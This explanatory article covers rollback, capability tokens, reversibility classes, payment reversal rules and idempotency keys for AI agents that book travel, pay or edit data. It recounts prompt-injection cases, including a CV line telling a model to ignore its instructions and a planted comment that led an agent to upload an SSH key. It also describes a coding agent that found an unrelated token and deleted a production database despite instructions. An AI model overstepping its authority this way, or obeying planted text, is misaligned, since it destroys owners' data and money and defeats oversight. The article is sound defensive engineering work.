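# Rollback and least-privilege capability tokens for AI agents that spend money or change data

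## How an agent with payment or write access causes losses

Rollback and least-privilege capability tokens are engineering controls that repair and limit the damage AI agents can do when they spend money or change data. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling software tools, using each result to choose the next action. *Rollback* means returning a system to an acceptable earlier state after a task fails, either by restoring data or by taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a charge. A *capability token* is an unforgeable credential that specifies a resource and what its holder may do with it. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program should have only the authority its present task needs. Both controls are decades old and were designed for programs whose steps programmers fixed in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it runs,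 and sometimes it chooses badly or an attacker controls the choice.

### Tool calls, side effects and commit

A company might give an agent €1,000 to arrange an employee's business trip. The agent books a €420 flight, which the airline will cancel for a €60 fee, a €380 hotel with free cancellation, and a €150 rental car, for a total of €950. It then records an entry in the company's ledger and emails the employee a confirmation.

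Each of these steps is a *tool call*, a request from the agent to outside software. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and the runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, turns that text into a real request. Some tool calls, such as a flight search, change nothing. A booking has a *side effect*, which is a change outside the agent's own memory. According to *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), most runtimes handle each request separately, checking or approving it, executing it immediately and returning the result to the model. So the airline has sold the ticket before the model produces its next step, and before anyone knows whether a hotel room is available for the trip.

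To *commit* an action is to make it final, so that the system no longer plans to withdraw it. A runtime commits a file edit made in a scratch copy by copying it into the real workspace, and commits an email by sending it. Chen and colleagues treat an action as committed once its effect becomes durable or visible to outsiders. This works well for emails but less well for hotel bookings, because the hotel sees the booking at once, yet the company can still plan to cancel it for free if the rest of the trip falls through. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a runtime for agents, therefore sends reservations immediately and commits them later, when the whole task settles. An action can be visible long before it is final, and most opportunities to repair it come during that time.

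### Why a database transaction does not cover the trip

Databases solved a version of this problem with the *transaction*, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the ledger entry requires a debit to the travel budget and a credit to the airline's account, and the credit fails, the database discards the debit as well. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all parties or nobody. It also describes "real" actions, which cannot be undone, with examples involving cash dispensers and airplane wings. Once a transaction has committed, the only remedy for a mistake is a compensating transaction. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone leaves the old payment in the books and pays the difference.

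The all-or-nothing guarantee works because one system controls every record involved. It keeps enough history to restore the old values and hides the new ones from other transactions until commit. Several databases can share a transaction through two-phase commit, a protocol in which a coordinator checks whether each database is ready to commit. The transaction goes through only if every database confirms, and a database can't back out after confirming.

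An airline, a hotel and a car-rental firm do not normally take part in such a vote. Each booking service accepts a request and returns a confirmation without waiting for the others. Travel was recognized early on as a hard case, and *The Transaction Concept* lists a vacation booked through a travel agent among the limits of the method. Mohammadi and colleagues use as their main example an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends an email. They state that nothing above the tools can release effects on different services as a single atomic step.

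Suppose the car booking fails after the agent has spent €800 on the flight and hotel. The company can remove the ledger entry from its database, but the ticket stays booked. Restoring the agent's memory to a checkpoint from before the bookings can make matters worse, because the airline still has the booking and the agent no longer has any record of it. If the agent then starts again and buys a second flight, the company is committed to €1,220 on a budget of €1,000. The sensible repair when the car booking fails is to cancel the flight and hotel, which recovers €740 after a €60 fee. If the employee has already read an email confirming the trip, the company can only send a correction.

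### Mistaken agents and compromised agents

An agent can cause losses without an attacker being involved. A *mistaken* agent is working on its owner's task but books the wrong date, pays twice, or does something nobody authorized because it looked like a step towards the goal. A *compromised* agent is doing an attacker's work. The difference matters for design because mistakes can happen in more or less any action, including those that are easy to reverse, whereas a competent attacker looks for actions that nobody can reverse, such as a transfer abroad or the disclosure of a customer list.

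Mistakes deserve at least as much attention as attacks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorize. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions technically possible, just as a real agent may be able to delete files the user never authorized it to delete. Four models were tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three runtimes, for a total of 6,864 runs, and in 19.2% of them the agent took at least one unauthorized action. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task, and it barely changed with reasoning effort (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

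Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 matched pairs of tasks in which the pressure to overstep came either from an injected malicious instruction or from ordinary circumstances. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of the runs with the malicious instruction and in 23.5% of the runs with ordinary pressure. These rates are not estimates for normal use, because the designers gave every task some pressure drawn from known failures. The comparison still suggests that a security plan needs to do more than keep attackers out, since ordinary pressures surely arise more often than attacks.

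An agent that keeps retrying a failed task can quickly run up a large bill. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report about an accounting agent at a financial-services company. The agent found a corrupted empty value in the ledger, and when the formatting tool it called for that record failed, it kept trying to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. The account is secondhand and gives few details, but a loss like this requires only a loop, a paid service and no limit on calls or spending.

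One of the two main ways attackers can use an agent's authority is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may well comply. On the business trip, a hotel's description could contain a similar instruction to book the most expensive suite. Database programmers prevent a similar attack, SQL injection, by separating commands from data, so that the database never executes what a user types into a form. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what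 comes next.

How often planted instructions succeed depends heavily on the model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed malicious instructions in files, configuration settings and program output that agents came across during long technical jobs. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average as judged by another language model, and 15.4% by fixed automatic checks. Success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Many of the models are small or old, so the range is more informative than the average. On a subset chosen for high attack success, warnings in the agent's own instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

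The other route to a loss is a stolen token, which an attacker can obtain through injection. In one INFUSE trace, a comment in a training script contains an instruction to upload a private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and the agent uploads it. The attacker can then use the key from anywhere without the agent, so a safeguard that inspects only the agent's tool calls will not detect it.

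Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler then overwrote the billing data, which the user had no permission to change directly.

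Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using for a given write. He proposed giving the compiler a capability for the statistics file and having the user supply one for the debugging file, with the compiler using each for its own purpose. A file name alone would then not give access to a file. An agent with the company credit card is in the same position as the compiler without capabilities. Text on a hotel's page has no authority over the card, but it can lead the agent to misuse the authority it has. Giving the agent only a token for one booking at one hotel, up to €380, leaves much less authority to misuse.

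David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and will always carry some risk, whereas a programmer could repair Hardy's compiler. The resulting advice is to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, and to put the limits in ordinary code outside the model.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. There was no attacker. The founder, Jer Crane, gave PocketOS's account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account soon afterwards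 in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then set out to delete a storage volume, though nobody had told it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this, so it searched and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it covered the entire Railway account. The agent used the token to call an operation named volumeDelete in a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. The volume held the production database, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

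Railway's server accepted the token and ran the deletion immediately. Users who delete a volume through Railway's dashboard have 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay. The backups disappeared from view with the volume. Crane assumed they were lost, based on a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

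The data had survived. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had spread to the backup entries, making them look unavailable. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery came too late to prevent the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday. Railway has since extended its 48-hour wait to deletions made through the API, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to change how customers choose a token.

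Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway does not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root" (root is the account that can do anything on a computer). Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, and that PocketOS ended up with the widest because the creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation supports Abdelwahab on where a token works, listing account tokens for everything, workspace tokens for a single workspace, and project tokens for a single environment within a project.

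Crane has the stronger case about what a Railway token can do. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes going through the steps of creating a project token and finding no way to restrict it to particular operations, so a key meant for changing production domain settings could also delete production volumes. A Railway customer, 0xsikipon, reports in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes but cannot rename them. Scripts that rename volumes therefore need a broader token, which is how overly broad tokens end up stored on disks.

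Either a delay on deletions or a narrower token would have kept the loss small. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with a 48-hour delay on the API, someone could have cancelled it that same afternoon. If the token had allowed only domain changes, Railway's server would have refused the request. Abdelwahab's remark that "the right scope existed" is too generous to Railway, because a project token would have stopped this deletion only if it was limited to staging. Managing the domains of live services presumably requires a project token for production, which would have allowed the deletion just as the account-wide token did.

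Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The Daily WTF rightly gives the list no weight as an explanation, since the rules were in the model's context and a model can write plausibly about any text it is given. More importantly, the agent went ahead with the deletion despite instructions against destructive commands. Crane concludes that a prompt is only advice and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. That conclusion holds up regardless of how well PocketOS managed its own keys.

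### Undo and damage confinement

Two years before the PocketOS deletion, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered the two controls together in *GoEX*, for actions that language models generate. They argued that checking a model's code or commands before they run is slow and hard, and that checking the result afterwards is often much easier. But reviewing afterwards is tolerable only if the user can reverse a bad result, which they called "undo", or knows in advance how bad it can get, which they called "damage confinement".

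To undo actions, the runtime pairs each one with a reverse action. Developers can supply the pairs, or the model can propose them. When the model proposes a pair, the runtime records whether the reversal worked, so a bad proposal should do harm only once. For databases, the runtime can hold a transaction open until the user approves it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows other users. It can instead apply the change immediately and rely on a reverse operation that the model writes, which avoids the delay but is less certain to work.

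Damage confinement is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it. The runtime also releases only the credentials a task needs, so a request to send a Slack message releases the Slack credentials but not the bank's. The implementation chose credentials crudely, by looking for the service's name in the user's request. Patil and colleagues left open the harder problem of working out the least authority an action needs.

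Undo and confinement are both old ideas, as Gray's compensating transactions and Hardy's capabilities show. GoEX deserves credit for combining them, because each covers a weakness in the other. In the business trip example, undo can cancel the hotel for free and the flight for €60, but it cannot recall a confirmation email that should never have been sent. Confinement can stop the agent from sending that email and can cap its spending at €1,000, but it cannot recover money the agent spends badly within the cap.

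*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found only 27 works out of 435 that offer any rollback mechanism, and none that tests whether a system can reverse a tool's side effects after the agent's authority has lapsed. A company could easily face this problem if it revokes an agent's token because it suspects an attack, then has to cancel a flight that only that token could change.

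## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Before a company gives an agent a tool, a person who knows the service should work out what the company could do about a wrong call and label the tool accordingly. The agent is a poor judge of this because it may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. The runtime should read the label before each call. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a classification of agent actions, treats such a label as a declared recovery contract.

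### Labelling a tool

Whoever writes the label has six questions to answer:

1. What does the call change?
2. Who sees the change, and how soon?
3. What reverses it?
4. Until when does the reversal work?
5. What does the reversal cost?
6. Who has to cooperate?

On the business trip, the hotel tool reserves a €380 room, and the hotel sees the reservation at once. The company can cancel it for free until the deadline in the booking terms, provided that the hotel accepts the request and the company has a token that still allows cancellation.

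Whether an action can be undone often depends on the call's arguments as well as the tool. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a database tool, execute_sql, that runs anything from a SELECT query, which only reads data, to a DELETE. Google also offers a read-only version and recommends it where possible. Splitting a tool this way makes its calls much easier to label. If a tool can't be split, ordinary code can classify each call from its arguments, as the adapters in the Atomix runtime do.

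Whether an action can be undone also depends on how it is carried out, as PocketOS learned when Railway's 48-hour undo turned out to cover only deletions made in the dashboard. For purchases, it depends on the terms of sale too. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent's runtime cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the €900 is lost. The same tool also sells refundable tickets, so a single label for the tool would be wrong for some bookings. If any of these details are unknown, the safe choice is to put the action in the least favourable class until someone finds out.

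### Five classes

A *read-only* action, such as a flight search, changes nothing outside the agent's memory. It can still do harm, because repeated calls to a paid service can run up a large bill, and a query to an outside service can disclose whatever the agent puts in it.

An *exactly reversible* action has an inverse that fully restores the earlier state. If an agent overwrites a file and the runtime has kept the old contents, writing them back reverses the action exactly, provided nobody used the new version in the meantime.

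A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a compensating action can produce an acceptable state with some remaining downside. For example, cancelling the €420 flight costs €60. The downside can also be a lost place in a queue or an extra line in the accounts.

A *deferrable* action is one the runtime can keep hidden from others until the task settles, such as an edit to a scratch copy of a file. If the task fails, the runtime discards the edit. This class describes timing, so it overlaps with the others. For example, an email can wait in a queue, but it should still be labeled irreversible because the label has to describe whether the action can be undone after release.

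An *irreversible* action is one that no later action can undo, such as disclosing data. The agent's users also need to see this label. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate software through its screen. Its rollback dialog previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for. Without these marks, a user who pressed "undo" could reasonably expect to get a settled payment back.

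### What three published schemes add

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when users change their instructions while an agent is working. It sorts actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action is reversible if it has an inverse, meaning a second action that returns the world to its state before the first. An action is compensable if it has no inverse but some other action makes the outcome acceptable under the new instructions.

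Zhai and colleagues call their read-only class "idempotent", which is a bad name for it. Engineers normally use the word for a call that has no further effect when repeated, and the paper's formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), has that meaning. Deleting a file satisfies the formula, although it changes data. Anyone who borrows the scheme should use the paper's definition in words, which requires that the action leave the world unchanged.

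The main theoretical result is that every algorithm incurs some penalty when new instructions conflict with a compensable action already taken, and no algorithm can fully satisfy instructions that conflict with an irreversible one. This follows directly from the definitions, so it adds little as a theorem, but it does indicate where effort should go. For example, a booking service can reduce cancellation fees by adding a free-cancellation option, which would help more than a better model that still can't change the fee on a ticket it has already bought.

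Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. An agent with one tool for each of the five actions of the business trip scores 0.2, because only the ledger entry qualifies. Adding five search tools raises the ratio to 0.6, although every booking is as hard to cancel as before. The ratio also ignores amounts and how often the agent uses each tool, so it is a weak basis for approving a deployment.

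When instructions change, the algorithm in *Revisable by Design* uses labels on each action to find the earliest compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions, and keeps all the work before it. On simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when undoing everything and restarting. A language model rated the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The tools in the experiment came with correct labels, but writing correct labels is the main difficulty in practice.

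Atomix adds a rule for what the runtime should do with each class. Mohammadi and colleagues classify effects by reversibility and by whether the runtime can delay them. The runtime carries out reversible effects immediately, including those that cost something to reverse, and compensates for them if the task aborts. It stages bufferable effects, such as local file writes, and holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until commit. An optional class covers services that recognize a repeated payment request and return the original result. The scheme depends heavily on correct labels. In a test where emails were deliberately mislabelled, 60% of the emails from aborted tasks were sent.

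Atomix and *Revisable by Design* classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call them compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction, while Mohammadi and colleagues call them irreversible. A correction is often enough when an email gives the wrong departure time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list. Since the same tool sends both kinds of email, it is better to treat sending as irreversible by default.

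POLAR turns the classes into a score. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person assign each tool that changes something to one of five tiers:

- T1: another tool exactly reverses the action.
- T2: the action is reversible while a stated condition holds, which the runtime checks against current data.
- T3: another tool compensates for the action, with a named loss such as a fee.
- T4: the action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate.
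- T5: the action reaches someone outside the system, as an email does.

Each label also has a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for the labeller's confidence. An action in T1 scores *w*, and so does an action in T2 while its condition holds. An action in T3 scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), and actions in T4 and T5 score zero. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the strict version of POLAR refuses anything below 0.80.

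Suppose the labeller measures the loss on the flight as the fee divided by the fare, 60/420, or about 0.14. With a confidence of 0.95, the booking scores 0.81 and goes ahead. At 0.90, it scores 0.77 and POLAR rejects it. If the agent proposes the booking and the confirmation email together, the score is zero. POLAR's main contribution is the condition in T2, which lets a label expire when a deadline passes. The score looks more precise than it is, and it would be the same for a €6,000 fee on a €42,000 purchase.

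Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six mostly small models. Task scores, which run from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, while one larger model lost 0.24 on the retail tasks. In the retail tasks, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returns and exchanges, which customers may well have been entitled to request.

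Even the airline gains may have little to do with the analysis of reversibility. None of the airline's tools were in T1, so a version of POLAR that recognized only T1 refused almost every change. That version gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether either version made the agent safer.

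These results count against using reversibility alone to decide whether a call may run. An authorized, irreversible payment is often what the owner wants. *Can You Undo It?* takes a more sensible approach, sorting calls into classes R0 to R4. Its default gate requests approval for R2 to R4 and leaves the rest to the client's own rules. It also checks severity and authorization separately, because a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

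### Payments

Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, which is too coarse for an agent that can pay in several ways. Different bodies set the rules for each payment method. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set the terms for chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the US network for bank debits and credits. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs most business wires. The Federal Reserve sets the terms of FedNow, its instant-payment service. A stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, is subject to the rules of its issuer and of the blockchain it moves on.

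| Payment | Who can reverse it | On what grounds | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation (a hold on funds) | The merchant, by releasing the hold | None needed | Before capture; an unused hold expires, usually within days, later for hotels and car rental |
| Captured card payment | The merchant, by refund | Whatever the terms of sale allow | The merchant's deadline |
| | The cardholder's bank, by chargeback | Fraud, non-delivery, a wrong amount and similar faults | Commonly 120 days |
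| US bank debit (ACH) | The business that collected it, by reversal | Duplicate, wrong account, wrong amount or too early a date | Five banking days after settlement |
| | The payer's bank, by return | The payer did not authorize it | About 60 days for consumer accounts, two banking days for business accounts |
| Wire (US) | The receiving bank, if it agrees to cancel | Once the recipient's bank has accepted: unauthorized, duplicate, wrong recipient or overpayment | The sender has no general right to cancel after acceptance |
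| Instant transfer (FedNow) | The recipient, by sending the money back | Any reason the recipient accepts | The payment is final within seconds; the sender's bank can only request a return |
| Stablecoin | The recipient, by sending the tokens back; some issuers can freeze them | The recipient's consent, or for a freeze, a lawful order or the issuer's terms | The sender cannot reverse a confirmed transfer |

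Other countries' rules can differ sharply. Under the main European direct-debit scheme, for example, a payer can reclaim a payment within eight weeks without giving a reason. A label should therefore record which rule it relies on and when someone last checked that rule. A card hold is the easiest entry in the table to undo, and merchants can deliberately use the gap between authorisation and capture.

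Most grounds for a forced reversal involve faults in the payment or delivery, not a bad decision by the buyer. If the agent books a hotel for the wrong week, a chargeback would probably fail because the hotel supplied what the agent ordered. The company then depends on the hotel's cancellation terms, however it paid. If a compromised agent sends money to an attacker, the company depends on the payment rules because the attacker won't offer a refund. A payment tool therefore needs a label for known merchants, based on their terms, and a stricter one for unknown recipients.

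### Data and disclosure

Changes to data vary just as much, and the result depends on whether a copy survives and who has seen the change.

| Action | Who can reverse it | Until when | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The owner of the data, from the previous version | Until the system discards that version | Later edits lost in the restoration, and decisions based on the wrong value |
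| Delete | The owner or storage provider, from a retained copy | Until the retention period ends | Downtime, and changes made after the copy |
| Publish | The publisher can remove the page but not other people's copies | Before anyone reads it | Whatever readers and search engines kept |
| Export to an outsider | Nobody; the recipient can only promise to delete it | Before it is sent | The recipient's copy and knowledge |

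An overwrite or deletion is exactly reversible only if a copy of the old data survives, so these labels depend on working backups and version histories. Even a full recovery does not make up for the downtime, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

Publishing and exporting are harder to repair because they involve people whom the company doesn't control. Trofimov and Novikov call the general problem phantom compensation. In their example, an agent sends a supplier an offer, then withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't undo the supplier's action. The agent's runtime has no compensating action to call because it didn't produce the supplier's action.

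Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. After a leaked file is deleted from a server, anyone who read it still knows what it contained and may have copied it. An apology or a payment of damages may settle the matter legally, but it doesn't make the information private again. A leaked password is a partial exception because the company can replace it, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of anything an attacker read before the replacement. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only available control is to decide in advance whether and when outsiders can see an effect.

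### Labels supplied by the tool's author

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a server offers tools and a client, the application running the agent, calls them. A server can attach *annotations* that describe each tool's behavior, but these convey much less than a company's own labels and are a poor substitute for them.

MCP has four such annotations. According to a March post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), readOnlyHint indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unchanged, and openWorldHint indicates whether it deals with outside entities. The other two bear more directly on recovery. The protocol's C# documentation defines a tool as destructive if it can make destructive updates and as non-destructive if it makes only additive ones. A tool is idempotent if repeating a call with the same arguments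 has no additional effect. If a server leaves the annotations out, clients should assume that the tool changes its environment, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside entities.

MCP's annotations don't show whether anyone can undo a call. A wire transfer arguably only adds a payment, so a server could reasonably mark it non-destructive. Deleting a record can be permanent even if it is idempotent, meaning that deleting it again changes nothing. MCP has no annotation for a cancellation deadline, a fee or a compensating action.

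A server can also provide deliberately false annotations, such as marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The main danger is annotations that would lead a client to drop a safeguard. If a client accepts an unknown server's claim that a tool is destructive, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. If it skips the prompt because the server marked the tool read-only, the call runs with no approval beyond the server's own label.

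Honest tool developers also make mistakes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises clients to check tools for consistency before exposing them to a model, and to isolate tools whose behavior is uncertain.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its sample. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on reachable servers and found that only 12.9% had a usable destructiveness annotation, since that annotation doesn't apply to tools marked read-only. Just 3.1% were marked destructive.

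*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive changed nothing, and 32 had no approval step by default.

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if clients asked before every call to a tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group. The share of pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, and the remaining pairs would involve destructive tools whose servers had marked them safe. Users would also face more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs requiring the user to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.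 A company that labels its own tools can avoid many of those prompts and catch some destructive tools wrongly marked safe.

### The five actions of the business trip

The trip's labels come from each booking's terms and the company's control of its own ledger. Nobody has checked the rental firm's cancellation terms, so the car rental gets the least favourable class for now.

| Action | Class | What reverses it, and until when | What remains |
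|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, €420 | Compensable | The airline cancels, until the deadline in the fare rules | €60 fee |
| Hotel, €380 | Compensable | The hotel cancels, until the free-cancellation deadline | No charge before the deadline, up to €380 after it |
| Rental car, €150 | Irreversible until someone checks the terms | Unknown | Up to €150 |
| Ledger entry | Exactly reversible; also deferrable | The company restores the old record, until someone relies on the new one | Nothing |
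| Confirmation email | Irreversible | Nothing; the company can only send a correction | The employee has read it |

The hotel booking is compensable rather than exactly reversible, even though cancelling is free. If the agent cancels and later has to restore the booking, it must make a new reservation, and the hotel may be full. Kang and colleagues label airline bookings the same way, because rebooking creates a new reservation.

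If the whole trip is cancelled before the hotel's deadline, the company loses at most €210, for the flight fee and the full price of the car. After the deadline, cancelling could cost €590, even though the agent has done nothing more.

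## Recording each action and making retries safe

Those figures are correct only if the company knows what the agent has booked, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose the agent requests the €380 hotel room, the hotel books it and charges the card, but the reply gets lost. After thirty seconds the runtime reports a timeout. If it treats the timeout as a failure and sends the request again, the hotel books a second room and charges another €380. Including the flight, the company has spent €1,180 against a €1,000 budget. The runtime has received only one hotel confirmation, so it counts €800 and would still let the agent book the €150 car.

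To prevent this, the runtime has to record each call before sending it, and the hotel's server has to recognize a repeated request.

### Where a call can fail

Mohammadi and colleagues test recovery by injecting failures at five points, and the runtime knows something different at each.

| Point of failure | What happened at the hotel | What the runtime can know |
|---|---|---|
| Before execution | Nothing | That nothing happened, if the hotel sent a clear refusal; otherwise it can't tell |
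| After the effect, before the reply | The hotel booked the room | Only that an error or silence followed the request |
| Duplicate delivery | The network delivered one request twice, and the hotel booked two rooms | Nothing unusual, because the reply reports success |
| Timeout | The request failed, succeeded or is still running | Only that no reply came in time |
| During compensation | The hotel may or may not have cancelled the room | That the booking existed, but not whether it still does |

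The last case is a reason to make cancellations repeatable too. *Rollback on Failures*, a guide from the workflow software company Restate, advises developers to write compensating actions that are safe to run twice and don't fail if the booking is already gone.

A better model helps with only some of the cases in the table. Recent models handle a lost reply well if they can look up what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes on six simulated services and instructed them to perform every action exactly once. After a lost reply, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the timed-out request was still running, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. With duplicate delivery, the figure was 74%, because no error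 prompted them to check.

### Recording the call before sending it

Databases survive crashes by means of write-ahead logging. As *LogAct* (2026), a paper on reliable agents, explains, the database writes a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the stored data. An agent's runtime can treat tool calls the same way:

1. It writes a log entry with the task, the step, the tool, the exact arguments and an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no further effect.
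2. It waits until storage confirms the entry.
3. It sends the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it adds the outcome, including the hotel's booking reference.

After a crash, the runtime does not need to repeat a call whose log entry records an outcome. If a call has no entry, the runtime never sent it. If an entry has no outcome, the hotel may or may not have booked the room, and only entries like this need investigation. The company can also use the log to review the agent's actions if it later finds that an attacker controlled the agent.

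AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two modes in Amazon's toolkit for long-running workflows. In the default mode, the software starts writing a checkpoint and runs the step without waiting for confirmation, so the call may have gone out even if the checkpoint is missing. After an interruption, it runs the step again. In the other mode, the software waits for confirmation before running the step, and reports an error after an interruption instead of rerunning it. AWS recommends the second mode for actions such as charging a card.

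### How an idempotency key works

When a request arrives, the server looks up its key. If the key is new, the server carries out the request and stores the result under that key. If the server has seen the key before, it returns the stored result without carrying out the request again. In the hotel example, the second request would return the confirmation for the first room.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how version 1 of the payment company's interface handles retries. The server saves the status code and body of the first response and returns them for every retry, even if the code was 500, a server error. Because a 500 doesn't prove that the payment failed, and a retry only returns the same error, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to look up the payment itself. In version 2, the server tries to finish the failed work when it receives a retry.

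An idempotency key identifies one request with one set of arguments. Since 2015, Stripe has returned an error when a key is reused with different arguments, according to its change notice, *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters*. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), assigns this error the HTTP status code 422. It uses 409 for a retry that arrives while the first request is still running. The client should then wait and try again with the same key.

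Suppose the agent reacts to the hotel timeout by asking for a larger room. The server refuses the changed request if the agent reuses the old key, but with a new key it may book a second room, because the first request may have succeeded. Stripe advises confirming that the original request did not succeed and is no longer running before sending the changed request with a new key.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and has a 30-day window in version 2, while the billing service Chargebee recognizes a repeat for only 30 minutes. Once a key has expired, resending the request can trigger a new charge. An agent that times out on Friday and resumes on Monday could therefore pay for the hotel twice, even if it uses the same key. The log entry should include the key's expiry time, and after that time the runtime should look up the booking instead of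 resending the request.

Li's experiment gives good evidence that keys are worth demanding from suppliers. In the original set-up, eleven kinds of action were unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accepted a key. When Li added key support to all eleven, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Among 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still running, none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or had changed it for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the end.

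### Taking the key from the stored intention

An ordinary program that restarts runs the same line of code with the same arguments, but a restarted model may write "a quiet double room" where it previously wrote "a double room, quiet if possible", or it may pick another hotel. If the runtime derives the key from the text of the call, the new wording produces a new key and the company pays for two rooms.

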